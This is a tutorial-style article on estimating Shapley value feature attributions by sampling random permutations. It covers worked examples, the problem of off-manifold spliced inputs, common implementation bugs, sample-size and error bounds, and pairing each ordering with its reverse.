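# Estimating Shapley feature attributions with random permutations, and using rejection sampling to stay on the data manifold

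## What a Shapley attribution is and why missing features need values

A Shapley feature attribution assigns a number to each feature of an input, and together these numbers account for a machine-learning model's prediction on that input. A feature is a quantity in the input, such as a person's age, and a positive number means that the feature's value pushed this prediction up. The method is named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Practitioners usually estimate the numbers by adding features one at a time in random orders and averaging the resulting changes in the model's output. At almost every step some features still lack values, so the procedure must fill them in, and careless choices produce inputs that resemble no real case. Rejection sampling, which draws candidates and discards those that fail a test, is one way to keep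 the filled-in inputs realistic.

A Shapley attribution divides up the prediction of a model f for a single input x, called the explained input. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, use the example of a model that predicts salaries. The attribution for age is the contribution of a person's age to the gap between that person's predicted salary and the average predicted salary. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) use a classifier that gives a Titanic passenger a 67% chance of survival, against a base rate of 32%. Being female accounts for the rise, while travelling third class lowers the chance and being an adult lowers it slightly.

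A linear model's prediction splits into one term per feature, plus a constant. If f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, then βᵢxᵢ is exactly what feature i adds to the prediction. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that this implicitly chooses 0 as the alternative value for the feature, which may be a strange choice for a feature such as a person's height. Tree ensembles and neural networks do not split into one term per feature.

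If we hide one feature at a time and record how much the prediction changes, we miss the importance of any two features that can stand in for each other. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the expression "1 OR 1", whose result is 1. If either bit is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so each bit seems irrelevant and nothing is left to explain the result. To avoid this, we measure what a feature adds to every possible set of other features, including the empty set.

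### Coalitions and the Shapley formula

Shapley originally studied games played by teams. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. The share an employee deserves is the profit with that employee minus the profit without them, as a weighted average over every possible group of colleagues.

In a model, the d features play the part of the employees. Let N be the set of all of them. A coalition S is a set of features held at their values in x, and the features outside S are the missing features. The value function v(S) is the expected model output when only the features in S are held at their values in x. It follows that v(N) = f(x), while v(∅), the value of the empty coalition, is the model's average output. The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that does not contain it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley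 value of feature i is a weighted sum of its marginal contributions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The weight is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i in a random ordering of all d features. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives an equivalent form, in which the weight is 1 divided by the product of d and the number of coalitions of size |S| that leave out i. Each coalition size from 0 to d − 1 therefore has a total weight of 1/d, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, the two one-feature coalitions have 1/6 each, and the coalition of both other features has 1/3.

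The formula solves the problem in the "1 OR 1" example. If both bits are unknown and all four combinations are equally likely, the expected result is 3/4, so v(∅) = 3/4. Once either bit is known to be 1, the result is certain, so the other three coalitions all have value 1. Each bit therefore adds 1/4 when it joins the empty coalition and nothing when it joins the other bit. Both cases have weight 1/2, so each bit receives 1/8. The two attributions add up to 1/4, the difference between the actual and expected results.

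The case for Shapley's weights over other weights rests on four properties. Efficiency means that the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Symmetry means that two features with the same marginal contribution to every coalition receive the same attribution. The null player property means that a feature whose marginal contribution to every coalition is zero receives an attribution of zero. Linearity means that if one value function is a weighted sum of others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of their attributions.

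Shapley proved that only one rule has all four properties. Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch the argument in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Suppose a game has value 1 if the coalition contains every feature in a set T, and 0 otherwise. Features outside T never change the value, so the null player property gives them zero. Features inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 1/|T|. Every value function is a weighted sum of such games once the constant v(∅) is subtracted, so linearity determines its attributions. In the "1 OR 1" example, the weights are 1/4 for each bit alone and −1/4 for the pair, which is negative because the bits are redundant. Each bit's attribution is its own 1/4 plus half of the −1/4, which gives 1/8 again.

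The theorem takes v as given, and the null player property applies only to features that never change v. From here on, a "null feature" is one that the model's output does not depend on. Such a feature may still change v, so whether it always gets zero attribution depends on how v is defined. Taufiq and colleagues say a good value function should always give null features zero attribution, and they call this requirement sensitivity.

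### Why nobody computes the sum exactly

A set of d features has 2^d subsets, and the formula requires v for every one of them. The sum for a single feature has 2^(d−1) terms, each comparing a coalition without the feature to the same coalition with it, so together the terms cover all 2^d coalitions. The sums for the other features use the same coalition values in different pairs, so computing attributions for all d features also takes exactly 2^d values.

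Twenty features give 1,048,576 coalitions, and thirty give more than a billion. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Each v(S) is also an expectation, normally estimated by averaging over many model calls. At 100 calls per coalition, 20 features require about 105 million calls. Fast exact algorithms exist for some special cases, such as tree ensembles with particular value functions. For games in general, though, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a 1994 result by Deng and Papadimitriou that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in every case. Sampling random orderings of the features avoids evaluating every coalition, but it doesn't solve the other difficulty, which is present even with two features.

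### A model cannot take an input with gaps

The value function refers to the model's output when only some features have values. A trained model normally has no such output, because a function of ten numbers is undefined when given only six. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced the widely used SHAP method for Shapley attributions in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values, and they replace the undefined output with an expected output.

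An older method avoids inventing values for missing features by training a separate model on each subset S of the features and using its prediction as v(S). But the number of models doubles with every added feature. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, used this method as a check on a data set with ten features and had to fit 1,024 random forests. The resulting attributions also describe the whole family of models, not the single model that someone intends to use.

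So the usual approach is to keep the one model and fill in the missing features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods that simulate removing features. Three choices define each method: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to study, and how to summarise the effects. The Shapley formula specifies only the last of these. In practice, removing features means drawing values for them from some distribution, running the model on each completed input, and averaging the outputs over many draws.

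A completed input of this kind is a spliced input, which combines the coalition's values from x with values drawn for the missing features. Suppose a model predicts income from age, years in work and other features, and the explained input is a 19-year-old with one year in work. If the coalition contains only age, the procedure might copy the remaining values from the data row of a 58-year-old man with 35 years in work. The spliced input then describes a 19-year-old with 35 years in work, which is impossible even though each value is ordinary and comes from a real person.

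The literature has many such examples. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a data set that also records gender makes pregnant men as common as pregnant women. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) gives an example from medical data, where a splice can have a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic. Frye and colleagues illustrate the problem with images, printing a handwritten digit beside five splices that combine some of its pixels with pixels from other data points.

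A model is trained to be accurate on data like its training data. It still returns a number for other inputs, but that number is a by-product of the learning method, and nobody has checked it. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier that happens to label pictures with many random black pixels as "dog". If we remove pixels by blacking them out, the explanation for a real picture of a dog will depend heavily on that quirk, although no real photograph would ever trigger it.

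The region where realistic inputs lie is usually called the data manifold. Frye and colleagues explain the word informally. If a few underlying causes produce many measurements, the measurements cannot vary freely, so the data occupy a thin sheet inside a much larger space. Splicing breaks the constraints that keep the data on this sheet. Real data often fit this picture less neatly. For example, years in work cannot exceed age, but that rule excludes only a wedge of possible pairs and leaves a broad area. Here "manifold" therefore means only the region one decides to treat as realistic, written Z. In practice, one has to estimate Z from data.

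### A running example with two features

The following example is small enough to compare the ways of filling in missing features by hand. Features 1 and 2 each follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9. The model is f(x) = x₁. The input to explain is x = (2, 1.5), so the prediction is 2. Feature 2 is a null feature, since changing it never changes the output.

The explained input is unremarkable. Among cases with feature 1 equal to 2, feature 2 averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so 1.5 is well within the normal range. If we hold feature 1 at 2 but draw feature 2 independently of it, −1 is a common draw. Yet in the resulting input, (2, −1), feature 2 is more than six standard deviations from its average for such cases. This input is possible, unlike a job that started before its holder was born, but it is so improbable that a data set of ordinary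 size would contain nothing like it.

Because f(x) = x₁ is known exactly, it is as reliable at (2, −1) as anywhere else, but a model learned from data would be less reliable there. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on almost the same problem, in which the outcome was feature 1 plus a little noise, and a second, irrelevant feature had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. They used 200 data points, with both features uniform between 0 and 1, and repeated the exercise 100 times. Among the data, the forest's predictions varied with feature 1 and hardly at all with feature 2. In the corners with no data, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions varied with both. A decision tree has no observations in such a corner, so it predicts an average from one end of the data or the other, and the end it uses differs from tree to tree.

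This requires both correlated features and a flexible model, which is a very common combination. In a larger simulation with ten features, Hooker and Mentch found that linear regression kept the right order of importance at a correlation of 0.9, while random forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated features above others with equal true effects. Their tests shuffled one feature across a whole data set and did not compute Shapley values, but Borgonovo and colleagues argue that SHAP is vulnerable to the same extrapolation because it also averages predictions over inputs with some features fixed and the others replaced.

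In the running example, three of the four coalition values are already known. Holding both features gives v({1, 2}) = 2, and holding neither gives v(∅) = 0, the mean of feature 1. Holding only feature 1 gives v({1}) = 2, whatever value we fill in for feature 2. For the fourth value, v({2}), feature 2 stays at 1.5 and feature 1 is missing. Since the model returns feature 1 unchanged, v({2}) is the mean of whatever distribution we choose to draw feature 1 from.

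## Averaging marginal contributions over random orderings

The Shapley formula is a weighted sum over coalitions, but the same number is also a plain average over orderings of the features, and a plain average is easy to estimate from a random sample. An ordering is a permutation of the d features, read as the sequence in which they join the coalition. Write Preᵢ(O) for the set of features that come before feature i in the ordering O. The permutation form of the Shapley value is

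$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{O} \bigl(v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O) \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O))\bigr)$$

where the sum runs over all d! orderings.

We can prove that the two forms agree by counting, for each coalition S that does not contain i, the orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The members of S can fill the first |S| places in |S|! ways, feature i takes the next place, and the other d − |S| − 1 features can fill the remaining places in (d − |S| − 1)! ways. This gives |S|!(d − |S| − 1)! orderings, and feature i makes the same marginal contribution, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), in all of them. Each ordering has exactly one set of features before i, so grouping the d! terms by that set counts every ordering once. Dividing the count for S by d! gives Shapley's weight for S. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) justify the identity with the same count in *Sampling Permutations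 for Shapley Value Estimation*.

A game with three features shows the identity at work. Let v(S) = [1 in S] + [2 and 3 both in S], where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 is worth 1 by itself, while features 2 and 3 are worth 1 together and nothing apart. In the ordering 2, 1, 3, feature 2 joins first and adds 0, feature 1 adds 1, and feature 3 completes the pair and adds 1. These are the contributions in all six orderings:

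| Ordering | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The later of features 2 and 3 to join receives the whole value of the pair, and each joins later in half of the orderings. The coalition formula gives the same answer. Feature 3 adds 1 to the coalition {2}, which has weight 1/6, and 1 to {1, 2}, which has weight 1/3. It adds nothing to the other two coalitions, so its total is 1/2. The weights match the table, where feature 2 alone precedes feature 3 in one of the six orderings, and features 1 and 2 both precede it in two.

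### Sampling orderings instead of listing them

Listing every ordering would take more work than listing every coalition, since ten features have 1,024 coalitions but 3,628,800 orderings. The permutation form is useful because all its terms have equal weight. If we draw an ordering uniformly at random, the expected marginal contribution of feature i equals φᵢ, so the average over any number of random orderings is an unbiased estimate.

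Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley applied this idea to the US Electoral College in 1960, in RAND's *Values of Large Games, IV*. In a voting game, v(S) is 1 if the members of S have enough votes to win and 0 otherwise. Every ordering has a single pivot, the player whose votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one, and a player's Shapley value is the share of orderings in which that player is the pivot. *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games* (Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui, 2021) gives the simplest sampling algorithm, which repeatedly draws an ordering, finds the pivot and adds one to that player's count, then divides each count by the number of draws. In one of the paper's examples, four players have 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, and a coalition needs 50 to win. In the ordering 3, 2, 4, 1, the third player brings 20 votes and the second player's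 30 raise the total to 50, so the second player is the pivot. Over all 24 orderings, the four players are pivots 10, 6, 6 and 2 times, so the second and third players have equal Shapley values despite having different numbers of votes.

The Electoral College also provided an early check on sampling. In *Values of Large Games, VI*, Mann and Shapley (1962) solved the 51-player game exactly, and their results agreed with the sampling study's conclusion that the system favours the larger states.

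Mann and Shapley's method was for voting games, as *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) notes. In *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009) developed a sampling method for cooperative games in general, where a marginal contribution can be any number. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) credits them with the first general version.

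Sampling orderings does not make v easier to compute, and each marginal contribution still requires two values of v. In an election, we can compute v(S) by adding up some votes, but in feature attribution, v(S) is an expectation over the missing features. If each feature has finitely many values, the number of combinations to average over grows exponentially with the number of missing features.

### The 2010 algorithm, line by line

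Štrumbelj and Kononenko removed this second cost by sampling the missing features along with the ordering. Their 2010 algorithm estimates the attribution of one feature i for the explained input x:

1. Choose the number of draws, m, and set a running total to zero.
2. Draw an ordering O uniformly at random.
3. Draw a random instance y, which is a complete input with a value for every feature.
4. Build a spliced input that has x's values for feature i and all features before it in O, and y's values for the features after it. Call the model's output v1.
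5. Build a second spliced input that has x's values only for the features before i, and y's values for i and everything after it. Call the model's output v2.
6. Add v1 − v2 to the running total, and return to step 2 until there have been m draws.
7. Divide the total by m.

Despite their names, v1 and v2 are single outputs of the model, not values of coalitions. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) illustrates splicing with the instances x = (3, 5, 7) and y = (2, 4, 6). Suppose the ordering is 1, 3, 2 and we want the attribution of feature 3. Feature 1 comes before it and feature 2 after it, so the two spliced inputs are (3, 4, 7) and (3, 4, 6). The two inputs always differ only in feature i, which here is feature 3.

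### Why one instance per ordering is enough

A single instance y is a very poor basis for estimating v(S), and it may seem that step 3 should draw hundreds of them. It need not, because the algorithm never uses v(S) by itself. Write f(x_S, y) for the model's output on the input that has x's values in S and y's values elsewhere. If we draw y without regard to S, then v(S) is the expectation of f(x_S, y), and so

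$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \mathbb{E}_y\bigl[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}, y) - f(x_S, y)\bigr]$$

Substituting this into the permutation form gives an average over orderings of an average over instances, which equals a single average over all pairs of an ordering and an instance. The difference computed from one random pair therefore has expectation φᵢ. Any one difference may be far from φᵢ, but averaging over many pairs tends to cancel the errors.

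Drawing one instance per ordering is also the best use of a fixed number of model calls. Let B be the variance of the true marginal contributions across orderings, and let W be the average variance within an ordering due to the choice of y. With n orderings and k instances for each, the estimate has variance B/n + W/(nk), so adding orderings reduces both terms, while adding instances per ordering reduces only the second. For example, if 1,000 pairs are available, ten instances for each of 100 orderings give a variance of B/100 + W/1000, while one instance for each of 1,000 orderings gives B/1000 + W/1000.

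Štrumbelj and Kononenko also had to justify drawing a complete instance y. They had defined v(S) as an average over the possible values of the missing features alone, so the set to sample from changed with the coalition S. They replaced it with an average over all complete instances. Splicing overwrites y's values for the features in S, so if S holds three binary features, each spliced input appears eight times in the sum instead of once. The average stays the same, and the same y works for any coalition.

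The algorithm uses the same y in both spliced inputs. Using two separate instances would still give an unbiased estimate, but a noisier one. In the running example, the model is f(x) = x₁, the explained input is (2, 1.5) and feature 2 is a null feature. When feature 2 comes first in the ordering, the spliced inputs with a shared instance are (y₁, 1.5) and (y₁, y₂). The model returns y₁ for both, so the contribution is zero. With two instances, the contribution would be the difference between two independent draws of feature 1, which has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Since feature 2 comes first in half of the orderings, its estimated attribution after 100 draws would typically differ from its true value of zero by about 0.1.

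The 2010 derivation relies on the strong assumption that feature values are uniformly distributed, so every combination of values is equally likely. A uniform draw of age and years in work can produce a 19-year-old with 35 years in work, even before any splicing. In the 2013 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko allowed other distributions, provided that the features are independent.

The code does not depend on either assumption. If step 3 draws y from the rows of a data set, the other steps don't change and the algorithm estimates Shapley values for the marginal distribution. Chen and colleagues describe this as a milder assumption, because it treats the missing features as independent of the coalition but not of each other. But the derivation fails if the distribution of the missing features depends on the coalition, because the two spliced inputs then require draws from two different distributions.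 A rejection step causes the same problem, because one of the two inputs may be realistic when the other is not.

### Walking through a whole ordering

The 2010 algorithm treats each feature separately and calls the model twice per draw, so m draws for each of d features take 2md calls. Much of this work is redundant because the input with feature i just added is also the starting point for the next feature in the ordering.

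We can roughly halve the number of model calls by walking through the whole ordering, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. We start with y and run the model on it. Then we replace the features one at a time, in order, with their values in x, running the model after each replacement, until the input has become x. The change in output at each step is the contribution of the feature just replaced. One walk takes d + 1 model calls and gives a contribution for every feature. With ten features and 1,000 orderings, the separate algorithm takes 20,000 calls and the walks take 11,000. Every walk ends at x, so computing f(x) only once reduces the walks' total to 10,001.

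Banks have used such walks without any reference to game theory. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes how analysts explain why this year's forecast of credit losses differs from last year's. They replace the loan portfolio, the economic scenario, the models and the other inputs one at a time, and rerun the forecasting system after each replacement. The answer from a single walk depends on the order of replacement. In the three-feature game, feature 2 receives 0 or 1 depending on whether it comes before or after feature 3. Averaging over random orderings removes this dependence.

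The contributions in any single walk add up exactly to the total change in output. If z₀ = y is the starting input, z_j is the input after j replacements and z_d = x, then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \bigl(f(z_j) - f(z_{j-1})\bigr) = f(x) - f(y)$$

because every intermediate output appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In Mei and Lin's setting the starting point is fixed, namely last year's inputs, so the averaged attributions also sum exactly to the difference between the two forecasts, however few orderings the analyst samples. When y is random, the attributions sum to f(x) minus the average of f(y) over the sampled instances. That total differs from v(N) − v(∅) only by the error in estimating the model's average output. The separate algorithm has no such property, because each feature's estimate comes from different draws and the errors need not offset one another.

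Individual attributions can be inaccurate even when their total is exact. After one walk in the three-feature game, the contributions might be 1, 0 and 1, which sum to the correct total of 2, but two of the three are off by 1/2. The likely size of these errors depends on the number of orderings and how one chooses them.

### Coding errors and how they show

The procedure takes only a few lines of code, but several mistakes in it produce plausible numbers. The three-feature game makes a good test. Use the model f(z) = z₁ + z₂z₃, the explained input (1, 1, 1) and the single instance y = (0, 0, 0), so that the model's output on a spliced input equals v(S). Then loop over all six orderings instead of sampling them, which removes the random error. Correct code returns exactly 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and each of these mistakes returns something else:

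| Mistake | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Storing the change at step j under feature j | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Reading a list of features as a list of ranks | 5/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/2 |
| Using the ordering 1, 2, 3 every time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Counting feature i among its own predecessors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchanging x and y | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −2 |

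The first two mistakes confuse a feature's index, which is its column in the data, with its rank, which is its place in the ordering. They are easy to make because papers use different conventions for permutations. Mitchell and colleagues write σ(i) for the rank of item i, so their permutation (1 4 2 3) puts four items in the order x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂. Mei and Lin write π_j for the input that changes at step j, so the same four numbers would mean x₁, x₄, x₂, x₃. These two orderings are inverse permutations. Either convention works if the program uses it consistently, because the inverse of a uniformly random permutation is also uniformly random.

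Suppose the program walks correctly through the list 2, 3, 1 but stores the change from the first step under feature 1 instead of feature 2. Feature 1 then receives the average change at the first step, feature 2 the average change at the second, and so on, regardless of how the model uses each feature. A clearly nonzero attribution for a null feature will reveal this error. Checking the sum will not, because the attributions still sum to 2.

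The second mistake in the table is to read entry i of the list as the rank of feature i and take all the features listed before that rank as the coalition. In the list 2, 3, 1 the second entry is 3, so the program places feature 2 third, after features 2 and 3. Feature 2 is then already in the coalition before it joins, so it adds nothing. Here the error does show up in the sum. But it disappears for any ordering that is its own inverse, which includes both orderings of two features and four of the six orderings of three. A test with two features will therefore pass, and so will a hand check of the ordering 2, 1, 3.

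Using one ordering throughout, perhaps because the shuffle is outside the loop, also leaves the sum unchanged. One can detect this error by rearranging the columns of the data and checking whether the attributions change. Swapping x and y reverses the sign of every attribution, because walking from x to y in one order undoes a walk from y to x in the opposite order.

Since features 2 and 3 play identical roles in this game, the test cannot catch a program that swaps them. Rozemberczki and colleagues work through a three-player game in which all the Shapley values differ. Players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 18, players 1 and 3 are worth 21, players 2 and 3 are worth 23, and all three are worth 25. The Shapley values are 32/6, 50/6 and 68/6.

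Another mistake appears only when the program samples from real data. In Python's NumPy library, selecting a row by its number gives access to the stored row without copying it, so a walk that writes x's values into that row overwrites the data set. The next time the program draws the row, y is identical to x and every contribution is zero. As the number of draws grows, the attributions shrink towards zero instead of stabilizing. Copying the row before the walk begins prevents this.

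## How many orderings are needed, and how to need fewer

Two runs of the sampling procedure give slightly different attributions because they use different random orderings and instances. The standard error measures this variation. Each draw computes one feature's contribution from one random ordering and one random instance. If a single draw has variance σ², the average of m independent draws has variance σ²/m and standard error σ/√m. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many draws, and gaining one decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many.

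In the running example, the model returns feature 1, which equals 2 in the explained input. If we draw the missing values independently of the features held fixed, every draw for feature 1 equals 2 − y₁, whatever the ordering. These draws have variance 1, so 100 of them estimate feature 1's attribution, which is 2, with a standard error of 0.1. Every draw for feature 2 is zero, so its estimate has no error.

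When m is large, the average is approximately normally distributed around the true value. It lies within 1.96 standard errors of the truth 95% of the time, and within 2.58 standard errors 99% of the time. If z is this multiple and e is the largest acceptable error, then zσ/√m must be no larger than e. This gives the sample-size rule

$$m = \frac{z^2\sigma^2}{e^2}$$

### From 65,000 draws to a few thousand

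Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied this rule to classifiers whose output is a probability. Each draw is the difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. Its variance is at most 1, which occurs only if half the draws are −1 and half are 1. For an error of 0.01 with 99% confidence, this worst case requires 2.576²/0.01², or about 66,300 draws per feature, which the paper rounds to 65,000. The formula does not include the number of features, so a model with hundreds of features needs no more draws per feature than a model with four.

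They then measured the actual variances on 23 data sets with eight types of classifier, using 50,000 draws per feature. For some of these data sets, the table shows the largest variance of any single feature and the number of draws the rule gives for the same error and confidence.

| Data set | Features | Largest variance | Draws for that feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | any number | 1 | 66,300 |
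| Chess | 4 | 0.44 | 29,200 |
| Monks2 | 6 | 0.31 | 20,600 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 0.24 | 15,900 |
| Annealing | 38 | 0.08 | 5,300 |
| Arrhythmia | 279 | 0.03 | 2,000 |

Most features have much lower variance than these maxima. In the Arrhythmia data, the average variance across features was about 0.001, even for the classifier that was hardest to explain. If each feature gets draws in proportion to its variance, about 18,600 draws in total are enough for all 279 features, while the worst-case rule would require 18.5 million.

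The variance depends on what the model has learned. A classifier that has learned little gives nearly the same output for every spliced input, so a few draws are enough to estimate its attributions well. The hardest case in these experiments was a neural network trained on Monks2, where the class is 1 if exactly two of the six features equal 1. On data sets small enough to compute the exact values, about 1,000 draws per feature gave reasonably low errors, and with more than 10,000 every estimate was very close to the exact value.

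### Bounds that hold at every sample size

The sample-size rule relies on the central limit theorem, which describes the distribution of the average as the number of draws grows without limit. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation With/Without Stratifying*, object that every real run uses a finite number of draws, m. At a finite m, the distribution of the average differs from the normal curve by an amount we can't determine without knowing the distribution of the marginal contributions.

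The objection matters most when large contributions are rare. For example, a model might multiply ten features together, with all ten equal to 1 in the explained input and 0 in a single instance y. The output stays at 0 until the last feature changes to 1, so a feature contributes 1 if it comes last and 0 otherwise, and each attribution is 1/10. After 20 orderings, any given feature has a 12% chance of never having come last. All its draws are then 0, so its estimate is 0 and the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width around that wrong answer.

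Maleki and colleagues replace the normal approximation with two inequalities that hold for any number of draws. Let δ be the acceptable probability of an error of e or more. If we know the variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives m ≥ σ²/(δe²). If we know only the range r, the difference between the largest and smallest possible contributions, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$m \ge \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2e^2}$$

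The paper prints δ² in place of 2e² in its final version of this formula, but its own derivation leads to 2e².

For the 2010 problem, r is 2 and Hoeffding's bound requires about 106,000 draws, 60% more than the normal approximation. Chebyshev's requires a million. At the worst-case variance, which this comparison uses, 60% more draws seems reasonable for a guarantee. But Hoeffding's bound doesn't depend on the variance, so it still requires 106,000 draws for the Arrhythmia feature that needs 2,000 under the normal approximation. The bound can't be used in the running example, because 2 − y₁ is unbounded when y₁ is normally distributed.

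All these numbers apply to one feature at a time. With ten features and 99% confidence in each, the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than e could be as high as 10%. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, gives a form of Hoeffding's bound that covers all d features together by replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(2d/δ). For the 2010 problem, it requires about 152,000 orderings with ten features and 244,000 with a thousand. The number of orderings grows very slowly with d, but each ordering takes more model calls. Jansma also warns that r may be as large as 2R if we know only that the values of v span an interval of length R, because a marginal contribution can then be anything from −R to R.

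### Estimating the error during a run

In practice, the usual approach is to estimate the variance from the draws themselves. If c₁, …, c_m are the contributions of a feature in m orderings and c̄ is their average, then

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(c_k - \bar c)^2$$

estimates σ², and s/√m estimates the standard error. A program that walks through whole orderings only has to keep a running mean and a running sum of squared deviations for each feature. The approximate 99% interval is c̄ ± 2.58 s/√m.

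A program that checks this interval after every ordering and stops as soon as it is narrow enough will tend to stop when s happens to be too low, because s is itself a noisy estimate. In the product of ten features, a program that checked one feature after two orderings would stop at that point 81% of the time, with an estimate of 0 and an apparent error of 0.

A safer method is to split the run in two. We first run a pilot of a few hundred orderings and put the largest s among the features into the sample-size rule. We then run the number of orderings it gives, without checking again. If the largest s in the pilot is 0.3, an error of 0.01 with 99% confidence requires about 6,000 orderings. To cover ten features together, we can require 99.9% confidence for each, which raises z to 3.29 and the number of orderings to about 9,700. A pilot can still miss rare contributions, so it should be longer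 when the features are likely to interact strongly. Štrumbelj and Kononenko suggested estimating the variance during sampling but left it to further work, and Jansma recommends monitoring it but doesn't test a stopping rule.

The tolerance should depend on the size of the attributions. An error of 0.01 is harmless for a feature with an attribution of 0.4 but could reverse the ranking of two features near 0.02. Checking the sum of the attributions cannot detect such errors.

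### Pairing each ordering with its reverse

We can also reduce the error by choosing orderings that compensate for one another. The simplest way is to follow each random ordering with its reverse, a form of antithetic sampling. A feature that joins early in one ordering joins late in the other, so each pair measures the feature's contribution to both a small coalition and a large one. The estimate remains unbiased because the reverse of a uniformly random ordering is also uniformly random.

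In the earlier three-feature game, where feature 1 is worth 1 alone and features 2 and 3 are worth 1 together, a single pair of orderings gives the exact answer. The ordering 1, 2, 3 gives features 1, 2 and 3 contributions of 1, 0 and 1, and its reverse gives them 1, 1 and 0. The averages are 1, 1/2 and 1/2.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that averaging over an ordering and its reverse gives exact Shapley values whenever v has interactions of at most two features. The SHAP documentation had already stated this result, but Mayer and Wüthrich could find no proof of it. A feature's own effect is the same in every ordering, and the value of an interaction between two features goes to whichever joins later. Reversing the ordering changes which one joins later, so on average each feature receives half of the interaction's value, which is its Shapley share.

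Interactions of three features break this result. Let v = x₁x₂x₃, with the explained input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of 0 for missing features. By symmetry, each attribution is 1/3. These are the estimates from each possible pair:

| Pair of orderings | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
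| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The last feature to join receives the whole value, and the middle feature of an ordering is also in the middle of its reverse, so the first pair gives (1/2, 0, 1/2). These attributions have the correct sum, but each one is wrong. If two pairs give different attributions for the same value function, that function must have interactions among three or more features, and one pair is not enough.

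Pairing can also increase the variance. Let γ be the covariance between a feature's contribution in an ordering and its contribution in the reverse. Jansma shows that K pairs give a variance of (σ² + γ)/(2K), while 2K independent orderings give σ²/(2K), so pairing helps only if γ is negative. Suppose three voters have one vote each and two votes are enough to win. The second voter in any ordering is the pivot, and reversing the ordering leaves that voter second. The second walk therefore repeats the result of the first, so γ equals σ² and pairing doubles the variance for the same number of walks.

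Many games are more favourable to pairing each ordering with its reverse. In one of Jansma's examples, three factors are worth 1, 2 and 3 alone, with an extra 1 for each pair present and another 1 if all three are. The first factor contributes 1, 1, 2, 4, 2 and 4 in the six orderings, but averaging each ordering with its reverse gives 5/2, 5/2 and 2. For the same number of orderings, pairing reduces the variance by a factor of 14.

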